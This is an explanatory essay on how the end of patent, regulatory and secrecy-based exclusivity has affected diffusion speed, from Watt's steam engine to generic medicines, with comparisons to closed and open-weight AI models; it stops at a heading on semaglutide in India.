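# How the end of exclusivity has changed the speed of diffusion, from patented technologies to AI models

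## What is exclusivity, and how is the speed of diffusion measured?

Exclusivity is a period in which only one party, or a few, can make, sell or control access to a technology. A drug company has it while its patent runs, a chemical firm while competitors cannot work out its process, and an AI developer while nobody else can train a model as good. Diffusion is the process by which people and firms adopt a new technology or replace an older one with it (Hall, 2004, *Innovation and Diffusion*). Economists and historians have measured how machines, medicines, chemicals and transistors spread once exclusivity ended. People who forecast AI now face a similar question: if one company's model can do something dangerous, how long will it be before anyone can get a model that does it?

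A patent owner publishes the invention and forbids others to use it, whereas the developer of a closed model, which customers can reach only through a service, keeps the invention secret and sells access to it. By the time a patent expires, competitors have had the description for years and needed only permission to use it. A company that wants to match a closed model is free to build its own, but it has to do so without a description, though it can buy access to the model and study its answers. The historical evidence is therefore mostly about the end of patent protection, which AI developers do not rely on much. The evidence about delays that remain after a patent expires may still apply to AI models.

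### Law, secrecy and cost

The TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, sets minimum standards for patents. The owner of a patent on a product may stop others from making, using, selling or importing it. The protection must last at least twenty years from the filing date. In return, the applicant must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out.

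Medicines in the United States can have a second legal barrier to competition besides patents. For a set time after it approves a new drug, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delays or refuses approval of competing versions. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* lists periods of five years for a new chemical entity, seven for an orphan drug (one for a rare disease), and three for new clinical research. These periods may or may not overlap with the patents, so a medicine's exclusivity does not necessarily end when a patent expires. The maker of a generic, a copy of the medicine, can also get 180 days of its own exclusivity by challenging a patent.

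A trade secret, unlike a patent, has no expiry date. TRIPS protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. But the law forbids only dishonest ways of obtaining it. In a ruling that WIPO reproduces, the US Supreme Court explained that a rival may lawfully obtain a trade secret by independent invention, accidental disclosure or reverse engineering, which means starting from the product and working backward to the process. A patent may also protect against independent discovery, according to *Trade secrets*, from the US patent office (USPTO). This makes a patent the stronger barrier while it lasts. A secret may last a century, but it may also be lost within a month.

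Owners often combine patents with secrecy. The German firm BASF patented the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia but left critical information out of its application, and US firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012).

High costs can also make a technology exclusive. Few firms can pay to build a chip plant or train a very large AI model, even when no patent stops them. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is four times what it was when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. This exclusivity ends when the plant or the computing gets cheaper, or when a rival raises the money. Closed AI models are exclusive because of both secrecy and cost.

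### How exclusivity ends

Expiry is the most predictable way for exclusivity to end, because the date is known years ahead. A government can also intervene earlier by issuing a compulsory licence, which permits someone to use a patent without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. Under TRIPS, the applicant must normally have tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms, although a government may waive this in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. TRIPS also requires that the licence be non-exclusive and mainly serve the home market, and the authorities may have to end it once the circumstances that led to it have passed. A compulsory licence may therefore add suppliers in one country and none elsewhere. An owner may instead grant a voluntary licence, which can also cover know-how that the patent leaves out.

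Independent reinvention ends a secret but not a patent, because a rival who invents the same thing alone may still infringe the patent. Secrets leak when an employee breaches a duty of confidence or an intruder copies the files, and USPTO's *IP Toolkit* counts both as unlawful. A court can order the thief to stop and to pay damages, but it cannot make the information secret again once it is common knowledge.

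The last way is deliberate release, which for an AI model means publishing its weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, stresses that release is permanent because anyone can copy the model, pass it on and run it where nobody monitors it. Release differs in this respect from a compulsory licence, which a government can let lapse.

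### Five measurements that can disagree

A claim that a technology "spread quickly" after its patent expired may refer to the arrival of the first rival, the number of suppliers, the price, the quantity in use, or follow-on invention, meaning new inventions that build on the earlier one. Researchers often measure follow-on invention by counting patents or patent citations. A hypothetical medicine shows how much these measures can differ after a single event.

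| | Year before expiry | One year after | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rival | none | arrived in month 3 | already present |
| Suppliers | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Price per pack | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Packs sold per year | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 900,000 |
| Follow-on patents per year | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Measured by the arrival of its first rival, this medicine diffused in three months. Its price took five years to fall by 80%. Follow-on invention did not change at first, then rose by half. The quantity sold fell by 10%, so by the measure that matters most to patients, the end of exclusivity did not spread the medicine. This can happen if the original maker stops advertising because competitors would share the extra sales. *Does Intellectual Property Restrict Output?* (Lakdawalla and Philipson, 2012) found that the output of medicines often fails to rise after patents expire, and points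 to marketing as a reason.

Quantity itself has layers. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, separate the presence of a technology in a country, the share of potential users who have adopted it, and the intensity with which adopters use it. A company with one computer and a company with one on every desk both count as adopters. The share of adopters typically follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, which economists write as

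share at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where K is the final share, b the speed and a a constant that places the curve in time. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes about 4.4/b years. With b at 0.5 per year that is nearly nine years, so a study that stops at the first tenth of users and one that waits for nine tenths will report very different speeds for the same technology.

Arrival and intensity of use can also matter at different times. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) attributes a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence in countries' incomes to lags in adopting new technologies, and the twentieth-century divergence to differences in how intensively countries used them.

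A usage lag puts such different quantities into a common unit, the number of years since a leading country was last at a follower's current level. Comin and Mestieri report that Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States did in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Researchers compare AI models in much the same way, but they count in months and compare what the models can do, not how many people use them.

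### Exclusive period, entry lag and uptake lag

For a forecaster the useful quantity is usually the whole time from a technology's first appearance to its wide use. It splits into a sum:

time to wide use = exclusive period + entry lag + uptake lag

The exclusive period here is the time during which a legal right keeps rivals out. The entry lag is the time from the end of that right to the first working rival, and the uptake lag is the time from when a rival first supplies the technology to when it is widely used. If no law protects the technology, as is usually the case with closed AI models, the exclusive period is zero and the entry lag starts when the technology first appears.

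Suppose a patent makes a machine's owner its only seller for 14 years. A competitor then needs 2 years to build a working version, and it takes another 20 before half of all factories have one, for a total of 36 years. Ending the patent 5 years early would cut the exclusive period by more than a third, but the total time to wide use by only 14%. Now suppose a pill has 12 years of protection, a rival arrives three months after that ends, and wide use follows a year later. The same 5 years would be 38% of the total.

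Ending a legal right shortens only the first term because rivals no longer barred by that right still need a plant, perhaps a regulator's approval, and often tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and that patents don't record. Buyers also have reasons to wait. Hall describes adoption as a choice between adopting now and adopting later, in which the adopter pays most of the cost at the start, cannot recover it, and does not know how large the benefit will be, so waiting has value. Suppliers can also delay diffusion. Hybrid corn reached some American states later than others partly because seed companies first had to adapt it to each region.

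The terms are not fully independent, though. Competitors who know when the right will expire prepare for it, which may bring the entry lag close to zero. If it ends unexpectedly, they have no head start, so ending the right 5 years early may save less than 5 years. Once a rival enters, it may also speed up uptake by cutting prices.

### Closed models, open-weight models and distillation

The developer of a closed model keeps the trained parameters (the weights), and other people use the model through a service. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a user, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them, and can also remove the safeguards, often easily. AISI therefore treats the time before open-weight models reach similar abilities as a window in which defenders can prepare by using the most capable closed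 models.

The frontier is the best capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. Models that require payment count as publicly available, but models that a developer keeps for its own staff do not. Because the frontier moves, a model's distance from it can be measured in test points or in time. The open-weight lag is the time between when a closed model first reaches a level of capability and when an open-weight model does. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or 8 points on its general index. This is an entry lag in the sum above, so it measures how long the first open rival takes to appear but not how many people use it.

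Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, while looking for a way to shrink large models. Their student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which carry more information than the right answer alone. For example, a model shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match the large one. *Neural Network Conversion of Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes the method more generally, with the teacher generating labels for a new training set and the student learning from them.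 The student does not need the teacher's weights. A developer that sells a closed model's answers is therefore also selling possible training material, which has no close equivalent in patent law.

### Difference-in-differences

Showing that the end of exclusivity *caused* a technology to spread requires knowing what would have happened if exclusivity had lasted. Nobody can observe that, so much of the historical evidence relies on estimates from difference-in-differences, a method that uses four numbers.

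Suppose a government opens the patents in one branch of chemistry but not in a neighbouring branch. Inventors in the opened branch go from 10 patents a year to 16, while those in the other go from 8 to 11. The neighbouring branch gained 3 without any change in the law, so we estimate that the opened branch would have gained 3 anyway. The estimated effect of opening the patents is therefore (16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3 patents a year.

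That last step is an assumption, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) calls parallel trends. The assumption is that without the policy, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, even if they started from different levels. Similar trends beforehand make this more believable but do not prove it. The method also requires that the policy have no effect before it begins. Patent expiry can violate this condition because everyone knows the date and can act early. A sudden confiscation is less likely to do so because it is harder to anticipate.

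After the First World War, the US government licensed confiscated German chemical patents to American firms. Moser and Voena compared patenting by US inventors in 336 narrow fields that received at least one licence with patenting in the thousands of related fields that received none. But the firms chose which patents to license, and may have picked fields that were about to grow. So Moser and Voena ran the same comparison on French inventors, who could not take out these licences, and found no effect.

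When patents expire in different years, the standard regression partly compares technologies that lose protection later with those that have already lost it. If the effects vary, the estimate can be negative even when every true effect is positive. Econometricians recognized this only recently, and it cast doubt on a good deal of older research. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign changed in 12 to 15% of comparisons, but in only 3 to 4% did the sign change and the old and new estimates differ by a statistically significant amount. An older study of patents is therefore not suspect just because it used the standard regression. Hull did not test whether the two groups in each study were on parallel trends, which is a separate requirement.

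## Did machines spread faster once their patents expired?

The end of a patent can speed up diffusion only if the patent was keeping competitors out. If something else was keeping them out, or if they had already entered the market, its expiry should change little. It therefore helps to know how long innovators usually have a market to themselves, with or without a patent.

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long competitors took to enter the markets for 46 major product innovations in the United States. It counted the years from each product's commercial introduction, not from the end of a patent, to the time when competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced from 1967 to 1986.

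Neither figure is close to the life of a patent. US patents lasted 17 years for most of this period, so one patent could not have kept competitors away for 33, although an owner might have extended its protection by patenting improvements. By the later period, competitors usually arrived long before a patent on the product would have expired. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall in the interval to the first firm losing its ability to make the product more cheaply than newcomers, as knowledge and skills began to move more easily between firms. Growing markets also contributed.

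The 46 products span a century, with only a handful in any one decade, so the direction of the change is more certain than the exact averages. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a book chapter on early entrants, also reports that competitors seem to respond faster than they used to, with both copies and substitutes. But it notes that "first" may mean first with a technology, first to sell a product or first to develop a market. James Watt, for example, patented his steam engine in 1769 but produced very little until 1775, so historians using different definitions could disagree by six years about when his lead began.

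### What a patent adds to the cost and time of copying

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of how much it costs to copy individual products. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to its first sale. Imitation cost covered everything from research to plant and marketing, including the cost of inventing around any patent, or achieving the same thing in a way the patent does not cover.

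On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. But for about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had tacit knowledge from long experience with related products.

Patents often delayed imitation only briefly. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years of introduction. The firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%; the median was about 30% for prescription drugs, 10% for chemicals, and 7% for electronics and machinery. They believed that patents delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

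These are firms' own guesses about what would have happened without a patent, so they should be treated with caution. If they are even roughly right, most expiries of machine patents should have little effect, because a competitor willing to pay 7% more could already have entered. A few expiries should matter a lot, so the average effect may be a poor guide to any particular case.

Secrecy does not last long either. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that competitors generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Since imitation often took several years, much of the delay must have come from developing, building and selling the copy rather than from finding out what to copy.

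For the Yale survey, reported in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues put similar questions to 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. One question was how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation and have a significant impact on the market. The table shows how many industries had each median answer.

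| New product | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | More than 3 years | Timely copying not possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |

Patents seem to slow copying here. In 88% of the industries, competitors could duplicate a major unpatented product within three years, compared with 56% for a major patented one. But even without a patent, which is the closer comparison for a closed AI model, duplication took more than a year in four out of five industries.

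The managers also rated ways of protecting an innovation on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new products, sales and service efforts averaged 5.6, lead time (a firm's head start) 5.4, and moving quickly down the learning curve (producing more cheaply with experience) 5.1. Patents averaged 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. For new production processes, which a firm can keep in-house, secrecy averaged 4.3 and patents 3.5.

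Secrecy ranked much higher in a follow-up survey in 1994. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked 1,478 industrial laboratories what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected. For products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50%, and patents came last among the main methods. Of the 33 industries comparable across the two surveys, secrecy ranked first or second for products in none in the Yale survey and in 24 in 1994. Among large firms, the number of industries where patents ranked first or second also rose, from seven to twelve. Cohen and colleagues do not know why secrecy rose. The two surveys used different scales, but secrecy also ranked well above patents in a separate pilot survey in 1995.

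Patents matter much more in some industries than in others, which helps to explain why machines and medicines may spread differently after expiry. In the Yale survey, product patents scored 6.5 for drugs and 6.1 for organic chemicals, but only 3.8 for aircraft and parts, 3.5 for motors and generators, and 3.4 for computers. Simple equipment such as compressors and power tools scored between 5 and 6. Levin and colleagues suggest that patents on complicated machines are weaker because a court can easily check whether two molecules are identical, but has much more difficulty deciding whether two components do the same job in substantially the same way. A competitor can therefore often redesign a machine enough to avoid the patent, and managers rated this as the most serious limit on patents.

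The Yale survey covered only publicly traded firms, so it probably missed many start-ups. A small firm without a sales force may depend on its patent far more than these averages suggest.

### The steam engine after 1800

Watt's engine is the most famous case of a patent that supposedly held back a machine. The older Newcomen engine wasted fuel because steam condensed inside the cylinder and cooled it at every stroke. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. According to *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008), he received his patent in January 1769. In 1775, with the support of the industrialist Matthew Boulton, he secured an act of Parliament that extended it to 1800. The patent therefore lasted 31 years, although the two men sold engines for only about 25 of them. They had built more than 500 by 1800, according to *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to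 their firm's archive.

*Against Intellectual Monopoly*, by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, argues that steam power spread faster in Britain after James Watt's patent expired. Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines per year while the patent was in force, and more than 4,000 per year in the thirty years that followed. The book also reports that the engines' fuel efficiency changed little under the patent but improved by an estimated factor of five between 1810 and 1835.

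Engine building did become far more competitive after 1800, according to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, which names Fenton, Murray and Wood as one of the leading makers. But prices may not have fallen as textbooks would predict. Boulton and Watt kept up their price and still gained orders, according to the excerpt from Boldrin and Levine's book in Mises Daily. Buyers may have been willing to pay for an established name, and Levin and colleagues make the general point that a brand can outlive the patent that helped build it.

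The rise in horsepower is weaker evidence than it looks, because averages over thirty years cannot show when growth sped up. If the horsepower added each year had grown by a steady 5.7% a year from 1770 to 1830, with no change in 1800, the average for the later thirty years would still be 5.3 times the average for the earlier thirty, the same ratio as 4,000 to 750. Showing that the patent mattered would require yearly figures with a visible break around 1800, and preferably a comparison with a similar machine whose patent did not expire.

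The fivefold gain in fuel efficiency also came late. Boldrin and Levine date it from 1810, ten years after the patent expired, which might suggest that the patent was not the main obstacle. But engineers may have needed those ten years to develop and test new designs, in which case the patent could still have delayed the improvement.

*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam contributed little to British economic growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The technology realised its potential only with high-pressure steam after 1850. On these dates, the uptake lag after Watt's patent expired was half a century, longer than the 31 years of the patent itself.

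Industrial machinery often spreads slowly. Mansfield reports that a set of important new techniques generally took more than ten years after first commercial use to reach all the major American firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing. Firms adopted a technique faster when it was more profitable and more slowly when it required a larger investment. Workers could also slow adoption, as when some local branches of the painters' union refused to use the spray gun.

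### Did Watt's patent hold steam back?

Boldrin and Levine also claim that Watt used the patent to block the high-pressure engine, which later drove steam trains and steamboats, and that this may have set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. The economists George Selgin and John Turner have disputed this in several papers. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), they said that the claim rested on a distorted summary of the historical record. After Boldrin and Levine revised their account for the 2008 book, Selgin and Turner found in *Watt, Again?* (2011) that it kept many of the same faults.

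Much of the disagreement is about how broad Watt's patent was. Nuvolari explains in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850* that the high-pressure engines Richard Trevithick built around 1800 did not need a separate condenser because they released their used steam into the air. Trevithick was free to build them while Watt's patent was in force if it covered only the condenser, but not if it covered steam engines more broadly. *Intellectual Steam* (2010), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, sets out the two readings. Boldrin and Levine treat the patent as broad enough to block rival technologies. Selgin and Turner reply that under the law of the time an inventor could not patent a general idea, only a specific device that used it, in this case the condenser.

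In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), Selgin and Turner agree that high-pressure steam developed only after Watt's patent expired, but argue that the delay arose because many people thought such engines too dangerous. They even suggest that the patent may have hastened the high-pressure engine, because it gave Trevithick a reason to revive a supposedly obsolete technology that avoided Watt's condenser. Watt himself had to find a similar workaround when a rival got ahead of him with the crank. He used a "sun-and-planet" gear to turn the back-and-forth motion of his engine into rotation, and most of the engines his firm built before 1800 were of this type.

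High-pressure engines had drawbacks unrelated to patents. They were compact and cheaper to install, but Nuvolari reports that the early ones burned about 25% more coal than Watt's low-pressure engines. A mine owner who had to bring coal from far away had good reason to prefer Watt's design even when both were freely available.

The case that the patent did some harm is stronger for engines similar to Watt's. Boulton and Watt took legal action in the 1790s against Jonathan Hornblower, whose engine Boldrin and Levine consider superior. From 1792, Trevithick fought for a competing design by Edward Bull in Cornwall, where mine owners resented Boulton and Watt. *High Pressure, Part 2* (2022), a history of the first steam railway, reports that he and Bull had lost every battle by 1796. These competitors had designs, customers and a willingness to fight in court, so they could have entered the market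 almost immediately if the law had allowed it.

Although Boulton and Watt sued over their patent, Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, used new archival material to argue that they were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license their technology. On this account, the patent made rival engines more expensive but did not necessarily keep them off the market. Bottomley even calls Watt's condenser an almost ideal example of how patents encourage the development and sale of new technology.

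The patent probably delayed some improved condensing engines in the 1790s. But Crafts's estimates make it hard to believe that it delayed the industrial revolution by up to two decades, since steam still contributed little to growth thirty years after the patent expired. Boldrin and Levine could answer that an early delay pushed back every later step, including the high-pressure engines of the 1850s. That would require the patent to have blocked high-pressure engines, and Selgin and Turner argue more convincingly that it did not.

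### Telephones, 3D printers and aircraft

Later expiries raise some of the same difficulties. Alexander Graham Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Independent telephone companies then entered in large numbers, many of them in towns and farming districts that the Bell companies had not served. People there evidently wanted telephones and other firms were willing to provide them, which makes it more plausible that the patents had kept suppliers out. But equipment was improving and towns were growing in the same years, which may also explain some of the expansion.

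The main patent on fused deposition, the kind of 3D printing that builds an object from layers of melted plastic, expired in 2009, and cheap desktop printers soon followed. But volunteers in the RepRap project had begun work on an open design in 2005, and they could use cheap electronics and free software shared online. Counting only the time from the patent's expiry to the arrival of new printers leaves out those four years of preparation and understates how long the work took.

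The Wright brothers' patents are another popular example of harm, because their lawsuits are said to have stalled the American aircraft industry. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) mention this example alongside Watt's engine and George Selden's patent on an internal combustion engine, which allegedly slowed the development of the car. They also note that Ron Katznelson and John Howells criticised the story about the Wrights in 2015. Its similarity to the Watt story also justifies some caution. Extensive records of a bitter patent fight don't establish that more aircraft would have flown without it.

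These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember a patent when a boom followed its expiry or when its owner fought off competitors in court. Thousands of other patents expired with little effect and were forgotten. If Mansfield's firms were right that patents delay the first imitator by less than a few months in about half of cases, a random sample of expiries would look far less dramatic than Watt's engine and Bell's telephone.

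Comparisons with a control group give better evidence, but researchers have mostly used them to study follow-on invention, not the number of machines in use. Nagler and colleagues summarise several such studies in their work on the transistor. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that later inventors cited a patent about 50% more often on average after a court had invalidated it. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found no effect of human gene patents on follow-on innovation. So some patents do hold back later inventors, but a forecaster cannot assume that a particular patent does so just because it is valuable or fiercely defended.

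## What happens to price and use when a medicine loses exclusivity?

Medicines give clearer evidence than machines about the effects of losing exclusivity. A generic has the same active ingredient in the same dose as the original, so a difference in the product is unlikely to explain a change in sales after expiry. Watt's competitors, by contrast, had to design their own engines, and mine owners had to decide whether those were as good. Generic companies also know the expiry date in advance, so they can have approved copies in stock before they can legally sell them, unlike the American firms that licensed German chemical patents after the First World War.

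The original maker can also cut its advertising or move patients to a newer product before exclusivity ends, so a study that compares only the month before with the month after will miss part of the effect.

### How generics enter the American market

Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to copy a medicine files an abbreviated application with the FDA and does not have to repeat the clinical trials, as Conti and Berndt explain in *Specialty Drug Prices and Utilization after Loss of U.S. Patent Exclusivity, 2001–2007* (2018). It has to show that its copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, that the body absorbs it in the same way, and that its factory meets the same standards. An application for a tablet or capsule costs $1 million to $5 million, which is small compared with the possible profit. But the FDA took an average of 21 months to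 review an application in 2001 and 33 months in 2011, so a company has to file years before it hopes to sell.

The company must then either wait for the patents to expire or file a Paragraph IV challenge, which argues that the patents are invalid or that the copy does not infringe them. The first successful challenger gets 180 days as the only independent seller of the generic. The original maker often responds by licensing another company to sell the drug under a generic label, which is called an authorized generic. The market therefore has two or three sellers during those six months. After that, any company with an approval can enter.

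Injected medicines attract fewer competitors than pills because they have to be sterile, which makes them expensive to produce. Studies reviewed by Conti and Berndt found two to five approved makers for a typical injected or infused specialty drug, compared with five to fifteen for oral drugs. Supply can also fail after exclusivity ends. Three-quarters of the medicines in shortage in the United States in 2011 were sterile injectables, and over 80% had lost patent protection and gained generic competitors. Inspectors had found serious lapses in the factories that filled the vials, and some of those factories closed.

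### How quickly brand share and price fall

*The Regulation of Prescription Drug Competition and Market Responses* (Aitken, Berndt and colleagues, 2013) followed six widely prescribed medicines that lost exclusivity in the United States between June 2009 and May 2013. All six had faced a successful patent challenge, and their exclusivity lasted about 5.5 to 15 years from approval. The table shows how long generics took to reach 60% and 90% of prescriptions.

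| Medicine | Generic sellers in the first 180 days | Months to 60% | Months to 90% | Competitors after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plavix (blood clots) | no limit | 1 or less | 2 | 13 or 14 |
| Cozaar (blood pressure) | challenger and authorized generic | 1 or less | 4 | 13 or 14 |
| Augmentin XR (infections) | challenger only | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Lexapro (depression) | challenger and authorized generic | 1 or less | 6 | 13 or 14 |
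| Lipitor (cholesterol) | challenger and authorized generic | 1 or less | 9 | 7 |
| Ambien CR (insomnia) | challenger and authorized generic | 3 | 13 | 5 |

Plavix had no 180-day period because its challenger forfeited the right by selling too early. Its generics reached a 90% share fastest, and the average price of a day's treatment fell from about $6.50 to $3.50 within a month. For the four medicines with an authorized generic, the average price fell at once, then stayed fairly flat until the 180 days ended, when it dropped sharply for all but Ambien CR. Generics took market share much faster than average prices fell, so someone who looked only at brand share would overestimate how much cheaper treatment had become.

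The generic share also overstates how much of the market the original maker lost. During Lipitor's 180 days, Pfizer's brand kept about 40% of prescriptions and its authorized generic had almost another quarter. The independent challenger got about 35%. Analysts attribute Pfizer's share to its large rebates to insurers and coupons for patients.

Prices depend heavily on the number of sellers. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), by the FDA economists Ryan Conrad and Randall Lutter, examined medicines that first faced generics between 2015 and 2017. With one generic maker, the generic price averaged 39% below the brand's earlier price. The gap was 54% with two makers, 79% with four, and over 95% with six or more. Some of that difference may arise because large markets attract more makers and would have had lower prices anyway. But the pattern matches what happened to Plavix, where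 many makers entered at once.

The brand's own price often does not fall after generics arrive, and Aitken and colleagues found that original makers continued to raise it. The usual explanation is that a shrinking group of patients insists on the brand and will pay more for it. The average price of the medicine still falls because most patients switch to generics.

Castanheira, Ornaghi and Siotis (2019), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Generic Entry*, tracked 95 American medicines that gained generic competitors between 1994 and 2003. The mean price of the molecule, counting the brand and generics together, fell by about 30% within a year and about 50% within three. Brands lose share much faster now than they did in earlier decades, so these averages probably understate how quickly a widely used pill gets cheaper today.

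### Why a cheaper medicine may be used less

Use of a medicine often fell after its patent expired, even though lower prices alone should have increased it. *Intellectual Property and Marketing* (Lakdawalla, Philipson and Wang, 2006) examined 101 American medicines whose patents expired between 1992 and 2002. For about 40% of them, the total quantity sold, including generics, was lower in the month after expiry than in the month before.

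One month is a short time, and pharmacies may buy more or less than usual while they change suppliers. But among the 95 medicines that Castanheira and colleagues studied, the quantity sold had fallen by more than 25% on average within three years. They also estimated that generic entry reduced a molecule's share of all medicines sold for the same kind of condition by 31% in pharmacies and 26% in hospitals. Some patients therefore stopped taking a medicine just as it became cheap, and fewer new patients started on it.

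Both papers attribute this mainly to marketing, which the original maker has little reason to pay for once competitors share the extra sales. Until then, it pays sales representatives to visit doctors and hand out free samples. Castanheira and colleagues found that spending on promotion had dropped by half by the time generics arrived, and that a year later the median drop was close to 95%.

Lakdawalla and colleagues estimated how strongly sales respond to each change. A 10% lower price raised sales by about 10%, and 10% less promotion reduced them by 3 to 4%. With the middle of that range, the combined effect is roughly

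new sales / old sales = (new price / old price)^−1 × (new promotion / old promotion)^0.34

If the price falls by 10% and promotion by half, the formula predicts that sales fall by 12%. If promotion falls by 95%, the price has to fall by 64% for sales to return to their original level. Castanheira and colleagues measured a mean price fall of about 50% over three years, so the formula would predict lower sales, as they found. With the same fall in promotion, sales should be about 80% higher than before expiry once the price has fallen by 80%.

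Lakdawalla and colleagues conclude that expiry raises use in the long run and that consumers gain, though about 15% less than they would if marketing continued. They calculated this long-run increase rather than observing it. They assumed that the price would eventually fall to the cost of production and used their estimates to work out how much people would then buy. Their data end three years after expiry, by which time much of the initial increase had disappeared and use of the heavily advertised medicines had fallen below its starting level.

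The medicines with little advertising are good evidence for the marketing explanation. Their sales rose after expiry and stayed higher, as a simple theory of monopoly would predict. They made up about 28% of the molecules but less than 10% of the revenue, so the simple theory failed for the medicines that earned most of the revenue.

Use of the old molecule could also fall because the original maker moves patients to a newer, patented version before the old patent expires, a practice called evergreening. Castanheira and colleagues found that this happened and that it increased the gains of patented competitors, but their main result held when they excluded those cases.

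### When to expect a rise

Aitken and colleagues found a different pattern in the six medicines they studied. Ten to twelve months after exclusivity ended, total use was higher for four of them, flat for Plavix and slightly lower for Ambien CR. They describe such increases as more and more common.

Researchers credit the companies that manage drug benefits for American insurers with increasing the use of some generics. These companies decide which medicines a plan covers and how much the patient pays, so they can push patients toward a cheap medicine even when nobody advertises it. When the cholesterol medicine Zocor lost its patent in 2006, insurers moved many patients from Lipitor, which was still under patent, to generic Zocor. Privately insured patients accounted for most of the growth in the four medicines whose use rose after 2009. Chains such as Walmart also began to sell a month's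 supply of some generics for $4, which helped people without insurance.

Six medicines is a small sample, and the way Aitken and colleagues chose them may exaggerate the growth. They started from the 50 most prescribed molecules in May 2013, after all six had lost exclusivity. A molecule whose use had collapsed after expiry would have been less likely to make that list. They also compared use before and after expiry without a control group. Still, a real change since the 1990s is plausible, because insurers gained bargaining power over the same period and the growth came mainly from patients whose choices insurers could influence.

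The effect of patent expiry also depends on competition from similar medicines. Castanheira and colleagues built a model with two patented medicines for the same condition, one of which loses its patent. If doctors see the two as near substitutes, the companies already charge lower prices and promote heavily before expiry. Expiry then cannot reduce the price much further, but it removes a lot of promotion, which helps the medicine that is still patented. If the two are very different, prices start high and promotion low, so expiry mainly makes the medicine that lost its patent cheaper, and its use is more likely to rise.

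Their data fit this model. On average, generic entry raised the market share of the remaining patented molecules by 15%. The gain was about 4 percentage points smaller in hospitals, which are more sensitive to price, and another 4 points smaller where the available medicines worked in more varied ways. It was 8 points smaller in small markets, where companies had less reason to promote heavily.

So use of a medicine should fall after exclusivity ends when doctors choose among similar medicines, give little thought to price and get most of their information from sales representatives. It should rise when an insurer or hospital steers the choice toward cheaper medicines, or when patients pay for the medicine themselves and many could not afford the old price.

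### Semaglutide in India

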